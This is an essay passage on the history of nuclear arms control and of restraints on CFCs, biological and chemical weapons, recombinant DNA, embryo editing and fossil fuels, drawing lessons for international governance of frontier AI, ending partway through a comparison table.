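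Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, international control became official American policy. In January 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a group of consultants for a plan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted most of it, and the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report was ready by March.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report identified a weakness in inspections. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so an inspector who finds one has to guess what its owner intends. The report proposed giving a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, ownership of all uranium and a monopoly on every dangerous activity. Any nationally owned plant of this kind would then break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its own plants across several countries, so that no country would have a large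 head start if the system collapsed and each seized the nearest plants.

Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only at the end of the process. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, so it depended on the Soviet Union taking part. It also required countries to run their power stations on "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb, but no such fuel exists.

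President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He had made the plan harsher, so that violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium.

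Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

The order of the steps was a real obstacle as well as a bargaining point. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Washington wanted the Soviet Union to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue, and it could keep making bombs in the meantime. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone had inspected the Soviet Union. Inspections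 thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably have failed too, though Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. Joseph Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials saw theirs as a source of power over him. There is less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, but Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the project.

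Bad information made Washington less willing to compromise. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last for many years. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

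Delay made the problem far larger. The United States had about seven atomic bombs at the end of 1946, although one of its war plans that year called for 196. By 1959 the two superpowers had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

### Smaller bargains, 1957 to 1968

The UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952. In 1957 it got the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the forum essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* calls a much weaker body. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed the agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Countries would get help with reactors and nuclear medicine if they promised not to use that help for weapons and let inspectors check. The superpowers could accept the agency because it required so little of them. It owned no mines and had no power over existing arsenals.

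The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the United States and the Soviet Union a stronger reason to cooperate. For thirteen days the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took nearly twelve hours to reach John F. Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. A hotline lowers the chance that a misunderstanding starts a war. It doesn't limit any weapons, and neither side gives anything up by having one.

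Six weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had tried for years to ban all tests. The difficulty was that a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

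The partial test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it barely slowed the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The five that had tested one by then (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but had to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. All other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. In exchange, they kept access to civilian nuclear technology.

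This bargain was plainly unequal, and the Soviet Union had rejected an unequal bargain in 1946, but this time both superpowers stood to gain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an explanation by the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so neither expected to win by racing, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. Most smaller countries also had reason to join, because they had no use for a bomb if their neighbours went without one.

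### Counting missiles, then cutting them

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first limits on the superpowers' own arsenals. In 1972 the two sides froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. They chose launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines. But satellite photographs couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and both sides responded to the freeze by putting several on each one. The number of warheads kept rising for more than a decade.

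They also agreed in 1972 to build almost no defences against missiles, because if one side builds a shield, the other needs more missiles to get through it. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that SALT cut little by itself but prepared the way for later reductions. The negotiators did gain years of practice in defining weapons and sharing data. But the deep cuts came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and accepted inspections that Stalin would have considered spying.

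The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first to abolish a whole class of missiles. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads and so gave off different neutron patterns. Inspectors could tell them apart with a radiation detector, without learning much about how the weapons worked.

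The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 then cut the long-range arsenals. Some of the largest reductions happened without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons.

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last of these agreements. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* says Russia continued to respect the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024, though nobody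 could be sure without inspections.

In September 2025 Russia offered to keep New START's limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *After New START* (2026) notes that the two countries had been under binding limits since the early 1970s. RFE/RL reported that US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026" because the United States now faces several. A week after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?*. Either government can now exceed the limits without breaking any agreement.

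### How well did it work?

Each limit left something important free, and the hardest ones came last:

| Agreement | Years after Hiroshima | What it limited | What it left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | 12 | Military use of civilian nuclear help | All existing weapons programmes |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 18 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 | New nuclear-armed states | The five existing arsenals |
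| SALT, 1972 | 27 | Launchers and missile defences | Warheads per missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 42 | Land-based missiles of medium range | All other nuclear weapons |
| START, 1991 | 46 | Deployed long-range warheads | Stored and short-range warheads |

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today. This 83% fall is a great achievement, but it began some forty years after the first bomb and twenty after the first arms control treaties. Most of it also coincided with the end of the Cold War, so the treaties can't explain all of it. They probably made the cuts safer and harder to reverse, because each side could see that the other was making them too.

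Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than people once expected. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the ones they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason for this success. South Korea ended its weapons programme in the 1970s, and Taiwan in 1988, largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted on it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated and left.

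No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some of that was luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, the officers of a Soviet submarine under attack from American depth charges considered firing a nuclear torpedo. By the crew's accounts, one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, talked the captain out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. The think tank Chatham House counted 13 cases of near use between 1962 and 2002.

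Nobody knows how close these cases came to nuclear war. The chance of at least one war was 12% if each case had a 1% chance of ending in one, and 75% if each had a 10% chance. The absence of nuclear war is compatible with both figures, so it is weak evidence that the controls were good enough.

### What a small inspectorate could do

Nuclear history is a direct test of whether restraining a technology takes as much money as building it. The nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their weapons in 2025, according to International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons figures reported in ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). This was 19% more than in 2024 (Le Poidevin, *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals, campaign group says*, 2026). The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4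 million, about $200 million, to nuclear verification in 2026.

$118.8 billion ÷ $0.2 billion ≈ 600

The gap is wider than the 440-to-one ratio of the cloud companies' capital expenditure to philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026. The agency also hopes for €159 million in voluntary contributions for all its programmes. Even if all of it went to verification, the gap would still be about 300 to one.

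For this money the agency runs what is essentially an audit. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check whether the amounts add up:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 510 kg, the missing 10 kg is a serious matter, because the agency assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits, and since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces to check for microscopic traces of undeclared work.

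Even nuclear material is hard to count exactly. A large plant might process 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error would leave 80 kg unaccounted for, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors make up for this by watching how the plant operates, which they can only do from inside.

The inspectors' successes depended on access and enforcement power, which their budget did not buy. Before 1991 they regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities while Saddam Hussein's scientists worked on a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. The agency learned the programme's extent only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors far greater access. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declaration of its plutonium, but the agency could do no more than report them to the Security Council. North Korea eventually expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested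 a bomb in 2006.

Access can also end suddenly. In February 2026 the agency stopped all its verification work on the ground in Iran, its director general told the board in June (IAEA, 2026). Its funding is also weak. The regular budget for 2026 is frozen at the 2025 level before inflation, even though the agency has a record amount of nuclear material to monitor. According to the EU, members owed it €124.2 million, nearly a third of their 2025 dues.

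The ratio of 600 is an imperfect comparison, because most of the $118.8 billion pays for arsenals that the IAEA has no authority to limit. Much of the cost of keeping other countries from building bombs is also outside the agency's budget, and goes to spy satellites, diplomats and the American forces that protect allies. The comparison does show that an inspectorate can cost far less than the industry or arsenal that makes it necessary. A few hundred inspectors can be enough when members have accepted a clear rule, the material can be counted and powerful governments are ready to act on a report of violations.

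### Did the protesters change policy?

Public opinion mattered from the beginning but did not always favour control. Zaidi and Dafoe find that domestic pressure helped push Truman to endorse international control in late 1945. But in a September 1945 poll, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the "secret" of the bomb, even though 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. In February 1946, news of Soviet spies weakened support for cooperation, just as the Acheson committee was finishing its plan.

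The first mass movement against nuclear weapons grew in response to fallout from weapons tests. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's teeth. Parents who had no opinion about nuclear strategy could see how testing might harm their families. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day strike against the tests.

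There is good evidence that these protests affected the 1963 treaty. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave campaigners outside the government more credit than arms control experts inside it for moving the president towards the test ban. The historian Lawrence Wittner, who drew on government and campaign archives in many countries for *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003), concludes that popular pressure repeatedly forced leaders into restraint they had not planned. The treaty had other causes too, as the Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders and both hoped to keep China from testing a bomb.

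Winning the treaty also weakened the movement. Once testing moved underground, the fallout stopped. That was the harm people could see, and most of the protesters stopped campaigning even though the larger danger, the arsenals, kept growing.

The second large wave of protest came in the early 1980s, when the Nuclear Freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York, one of the largest demonstrations in American history. Voters that year backed a freeze in all but one of the states that held a referendum, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

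The campaign failed to win its demand. Ronald Reagan never agreed to a freeze, the United States sent new missiles to Europe in late 1983, and Reagan won 49 states the following year. There is stronger evidence that the campaign had indirect influence. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf finds in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest helped push American governments, including Reagan's, into arms talks. Wittner adds that Gorbachev listened to Western scientists and doctors who opposed nuclear weapons.

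Other scholars give the movement less credit. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan softened in early 1984 mainly because the war scares of the previous autumn showed him how easily a nuclear war could begin. The two explanations are compatible, since a frightened president is easier to persuade when voters already want talks. The most defensible reading is that protest got leaders to negotiate sooner and made it harder for them to walk away. It had much less influence on what they signed, and it could not produce an agreement while the Soviet leadership refused inspections.

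### Is the bomb a good guide to AI?

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) calls the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons well worn. Technology executives and the UN secretary-general have used it. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, ranging from studies of the 1940s to proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

The best argument for comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that there are very few other cases. Both technologies came out of fast-moving science, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm across borders. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear arms control is also the longest record of hostile superpowers finding ways to check on each other. A government that wants to know how rivals can agree to hold back a technology they both consider decisive has no better precedent to study.

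Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons mainly object that the materials differ. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, take huge plants to produce and give off radiation. AI models are software, which anyone can copy in minutes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles were. Training a frontier model requires a very large number of specialised chips, which are the closest thing AI has to uranium. But chips don't give off radiation, and once someone has leaked a trained model, controls on the chips that trained it come too late.

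A second difference is that the bomb had no customers apart from governments, whereas AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from the same models that worry safety researchers. A country could give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but if it limited frontier AI, it would lose some of the technology's benefits. This is a serious objection to the comparison, though the difference was less obvious in 1946, when many people expected atomic energy to bring nearly free electricity and new medicines. That is why the planners wanted to control it instead of simply banning it.

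Private ownership also makes negotiation harder. States built the bomb, so the governments that signed treaties could order their own laboratories to comply. With AI, governments would first have to bring companies under control at home, because international bodies are poorly suited to negotiating with companies directly. But governments can regulate private companies when they choose to, as they do with nuclear power stations, many of which are privately owned.

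People had also seen what an atomic bomb does, whereas no one has seen an AI catastrophe and experts still disagree about whether one is likely. Visible harm seems to have helped bring about nuclear controls, but it was far from sufficient. The photographs from Hiroshima surely helped the Acheson committee get a hearing, but they did not produce an agreement. The test ban came eighteen years after the bombing, and only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war.

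The most damaging objection, which gets less attention, is that AI has no obvious point at which further advances stop being worth much. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add much less value once a country can survive an attack and strike back. A superpower with enough missiles to destroy its rival gains little from another thousand, so it can stop building them. If a better AI model always brings more profit and more power, each side will always have a reason to build one, and a limit like SALT's will be much harder to sustain.

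Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, including ease of verification, commercial value and the availability of substitutes, and rates AI harder to control on most of them. The ratings are one person's judgment and do not weigh the dimensions against each other. They also leave out some differences that make AI easier to control. Rivals today know much more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and their interests conflict less completely. No country has a monopoly on AI like the nuclear monopoly that made a fair exchange so hard to design then. But near-equality is also dangerous, because race models predict that developers take the greatest risks when a rival is close behind.

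### Lessons that survive the differences

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts, helps people avoid plans that failed before, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. There is precedent for a great power considering such proposals. In 1946 the United States, then the world's only nuclear power, officially offered to hand its bombs to an international body.

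Concepts borrowed from nuclear strategy need the most care. Some strategists have adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Such threats have a precedent in the years when only the United States had the bomb, and several American generals and newspaper columnists called for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build one. Truman did not take the advice, but if a plan depends on sabotage, someone will always be tempted to strike early.

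Baruch's failure is the most useful of the warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a rival will not accept an agreement that locks in the other side's lead. An American proposal to freeze AI at current levels while keeping export controls on chips would probably look to Beijing much as Baruch's plan looked to Moscow. An agreement would have more chance if each step burdened both sides about equally and left neither vulnerable if the other stopped halfway.

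Secrecy is a poor substitute for an agreement. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a study of the bomb's development that Hatz reviews, notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the most closely guarded project of the war. An AI company that plans to race ahead and then use its lead for safety work should expect rivals to learn its main ideas and follow soon after. Secrecy also kept Truman from seeing the best estimate of how long the American lead would last, and governments that rely on a few companies for information about unreleased models could be left uninformed in the same way.

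The successful agreements were narrow at first. Negotiators limited what they could already check, such as explosions in the atmosphere and missile silos, and left the rest for later. This got agreements signed, but each side then shifted its effort to what was still allowed, such as underground tests and extra warheads. An AI treaty that limited only the size of training runs would encourage developers to look for gains elsewhere, so negotiators would need a way to revise it quickly.

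The nuclear record is least reassuring on timing. Governments had 23 years between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they could learn during those years because no crisis turned into a nuclear war. In Gan's model of three racing AI companies, the dangerous period lasts 18 months. A response at the nuclear pace would begin long after it ended, which is a strong reason to draft an agreement, train inspectors and build a hotline before anyone is frightened enough to demand them.

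## What other controlled technologies show

Nuclear weapons are an unusual precedent for AI because they never had private customers. Governments and scientists have also tried to restrict refrigerants, biological weapons, nerve agents, gene editing and fossil fuels. The results range from near-complete success to failure, as when one sponsor of a treaty secretly broke it on a huge scale.

### The ozone layer

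Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

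In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) trace how the American company DuPont, which had almost a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, went from fighting limits on CFCs to supporting them. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science. American consumer companies and regulators began removing CFCs from spray cans without waiting. American producers lost about a fifth of the world market as a result and were left with too many factories, so prices stagnated for more than a decade. DuPont had identified some substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive to sell, and it stopped funding the research when the danger seemed to recede.

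In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody yet knew what caused it, but it frightened people in a way that a slow decline had not. The following year, DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. In September 1986 the company supported an international limit on CFCs. It expected strict American rules otherwise, and it also saw a better business in substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs and which few rivals could make. But customers would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs.

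A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988 new measurements showed that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont called for a complete phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* described this as a dramatic reversal. Substitutes for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were still at least five years away in 1988, but the treaty's members agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990.

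Maxwell and Briscoe's emphasis on profit explains DuPont's conduct in 1986 more convincingly than its executives' statement that they had simply followed the science, since the company had considered the science too uncertain for as long as delay was profitable. But the evidence, the threat of regulation and the prospect of profit all emerged within about two years, so it is hard to say which would have been enough alone.

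Trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. Under the treaty's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, unless a non-member could show that it was obeying the limits. According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about which purpose had mattered more, bringing countries in or stopping production from moving to countries that stayed out.

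Poorer countries argued that rich ones had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. The treaty's Multilateral Fund has collected pledges of $5.14 billion since 1991 and supported projects in 144 countries. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much in about two and a half days, before adjusting for inflation. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, almost half of it left over from earlier rounds.

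The Ozone Secretariat says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that the 2022 scientific assessment projected ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2040 across most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

Compliance has not been perfect. Countries report their own production, and scientists check the reports by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, whose production had been illegal since 2010, had risen by a quarter. They traced 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. China stepped up its inspections, and NOAA (2021), the American agency that led the discovery, reports that global emissions fell by 26% in a year. The cheating had gone on for about five years before anyone exposed it, but it did little lasting damage because the ozone layer changes slowly.

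An exemption may matter more than the cheating. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of them would leak and that production would shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put typical leakage at 3.6% and find that production is rising. They expect these emissions to delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years unless governments act. The EU's AI Act carries a similar risk, since most of its duties don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

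Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances like the one between DuPont and environmental groups coalitions of "the green and the greedy", and they advise regulators to look for companies that would gain from a rule. Some AI developers might also gain from a common limit on new models. But DuPont had a replacement to sell, while no AI company has a safer product that does everything a frontier model does and would become profitable once governments restricted the dangerous one.

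### Germ weapons and the missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but its members created no inspection body. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on vaccines and other civilian products. Together with military laboratories, it became the largest biological weapons programme in history and employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists produced anthrax and smallpox for use in war and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

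The programme was nearly exposed in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody outside the country had the right to inspect the site. Proof came only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, twenty years after the signing.

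The lack of inspections also made cheating easier to justify. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed them, but many Soviet officials assumed the Americans were still hiding a programme. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet Union's work in Sverdlovsk. They might also have weakened the Soviet case for having a programme at all, by letting Soviet inspectors check American sites in Maryland.

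It is less certain that inspections would have worked. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a small stock of bacteria can become a large one within weeks. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had extraordinary powers in Iraq, yet it took them until 1995 to make the government admit that it had produced biological weapons. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, credits the treaty with helping to prevent a catastrophe for over fifty years, but warns that it still has no means of verifying compliance and no permanent body to track scientific advances.

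### Chemical weapons and a working industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, comes closer to what a treaty on AI would need, because its inspectors enter ordinary commercial factories. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink but is also one step away from mustard gas.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The rules are strictest for nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and looser for chemicals that factories make in thousands of tonnes. Companies declare production above set amounts to their governments, which pass the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW inspects about 240 industrial sites in a normal year. A company may cover equipment or withhold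 documents to protect trade secrets, as long as it gives inspectors another way to confirm that it is not making weapons. Large chemical companies helped design this system, partly because they wanted rules they could accept and partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries that don't join.

Member governments pay for the OPCW, whose budget is roughly €80 million a year. The world's chemical companies sell more than €5 trillion of products a year, roughly 60,000 times that budget. Sales are a poor measure of investment, but this example, like the nuclear one, shows that inspections can cost very little compared with the size of the industry being inspected.

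By July 2023 the countries that had declared chemical weapons had destroyed all of them, about 72,000 tonnes. Each country was supposed to pay for destroying its own, but the United States and other governments covered part of Russia's costs and most of Syria's. The Chemical Weapons Convention works much less well against governments that hide weapons. Syria joined in 2013, declared 1,300 tonnes and went on using chemical weapons against its own people. In 2018 attackers used a Russian-developed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, a year after Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks. Any member can demand a surprise inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years, so this power probably deters very little.

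*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for controls on AI chips, describes the nuclear and chemical inspectorates as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. The chemical inspectorate is the better guide to handling trade secrets, but it is less helpful on what AI inspectors should look for, because a sample can be tested for sarin and no comparable test shows whether a model is dangerous.

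### Scientists who stopped themselves

In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. They feared creating a bacterium that could spread cancer or resist antibiotics. Researchers largely complied. The following February about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments required stronger physical barriers, and scientists were to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

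In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into conditions for its grants. This made the rules binding on most of the researchers without a new law, because they depended on public money. Companies followed the rules voluntarily.

The feared dangers never appeared, so regulators relaxed the rules within a few years. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can pause research, but not that the pause prevented any harm. The pause was also short, and the meeting was meant to let the work resume. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) mentions an earlier comparison of Asilomar with AI that found similarities, such as new and uncertain risks that were complicated to reason about. Berg doubted that the method would work as well again. He wrote in 2008 that most of the scientists in 1975 had worked for public institutions, while many now worked for companies. Working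 for companies is even more common in frontier AI, whose developers ignored the 2023 request for a six-month pause.

Editing human embryos was a harder test of scientists' self-restraint. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to its use. Three years later He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had altered a gene in embryos that became twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Several scientists abroad had known about his plans but had not stopped him or reported him publicly.

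Colleagues condemned He within hours, China halted his work within days, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime. The scientists' declaration had not prevented the births, but because of it, almost everyone agreed at once that He had broken a rule. Restraint has required fairly little sacrifice, because couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually have embryos screened instead. It may not last if the embryo-editing business grows, and by 2025 start-ups were raising money to develop the technology.

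### Climate change

Unlike germs and nerve gas, fossil fuels resemble AI in that almost everyone benefits from using them. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions. It has to report its progress and let experts review the report, but it faces no penalty for missing the target. The United States has left the agreement twice.

Participation is still very wide. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a draft decision from November's UN climate conference, counts 167 new national plans. If countries carried out all of them, the world would warm by around 2.6°C, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the agreement. Those figures overstate the agreement's effect, because they assume that countries keep their promises and because some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are about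 two-thirds higher than in 1990, just before the negotiations began.

Maxwell and Briscoe expected this in 1997. Limits on CFCs spread small costs over millions of refrigerator buyers and gave a few producers something more profitable to sell. Climate policy instead concentrates the costs on powerful industries and spreads the benefits over everyone.

Rich countries were also slow to provide climate funding. They promised poorer countries $100 billion a year by 2020 and reached that amount two years late. The greatest progress has come from cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, and public subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere did much to lower their prices. Governments therefore helped create substitutes for fossil fuels that were not available at a competitive price before. The equivalent for AI would be to fund systems that deliver most of the benefits with much less of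 the danger, but nobody knows whether such systems are possible.

### Which cases people remember

Any list of precedents for controlling technology is likely to be biased toward successes, because people tend to start with famous treaties, and treaties become famous partly by succeeding. Few people remember the Hague declaration of 1899, which banned shells designed to spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead of shells, and within months both sides were using gas. Navies also abandoned the 1936 rules requiring submarines to protect the crews of merchant ships during the Second World War.

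Some restraint also lasted because it required little sacrifice. The United States gave up biological weapons when it had thousands of nuclear ones. Dasdan describes chemical and biological weapons as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional arms. A government's promise not to use a bad weapon is weak evidence that it would give up a very good one.

Lists of arms treaties can also bias the comparison the other way, because they leave out civilian technologies that governments restricted even though companies wanted to sell them. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, European countries grow almost no genetically modified crops, and the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973. Many experts think some of these decisions were mistakes, but the decisions show that governments do sometimes restrict profitable technologies.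 In each case, though, people had substitutes, such as coal, ordinary maize or slower aeroplanes.

A fairer test would take every technology that prominent experts wanted to restrain and count how many were restrained, and for how long. Without such a count, the cases can suggest which conditions matter, but they are not enough to estimate the odds of restraining AI.

### How frontier AI compares

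In the table, 2 means a condition made restraint easier, 1 means its effect was mixed, and 0 means it made restraint harder. A technology with little commercial value therefore scores 2 in that column.

| Technology | Key actors | Commercial value | Visible harm | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 2: few producers | 1: modest | 2: ozone hole | 2: costlier chemicals | 2: air samples | 2: decades |
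| Chemical weapons | 1: few arsenals, many factories | 2: none as weapons | 2: First World War | 2: conventional arms | 1: declared sites | 2: decades |
| Nuclear weapons | 2: few states | 2: none as weapons | 2: Hiroshima | 1: allies' protection | 1: good with access | 1: decades, with luck |
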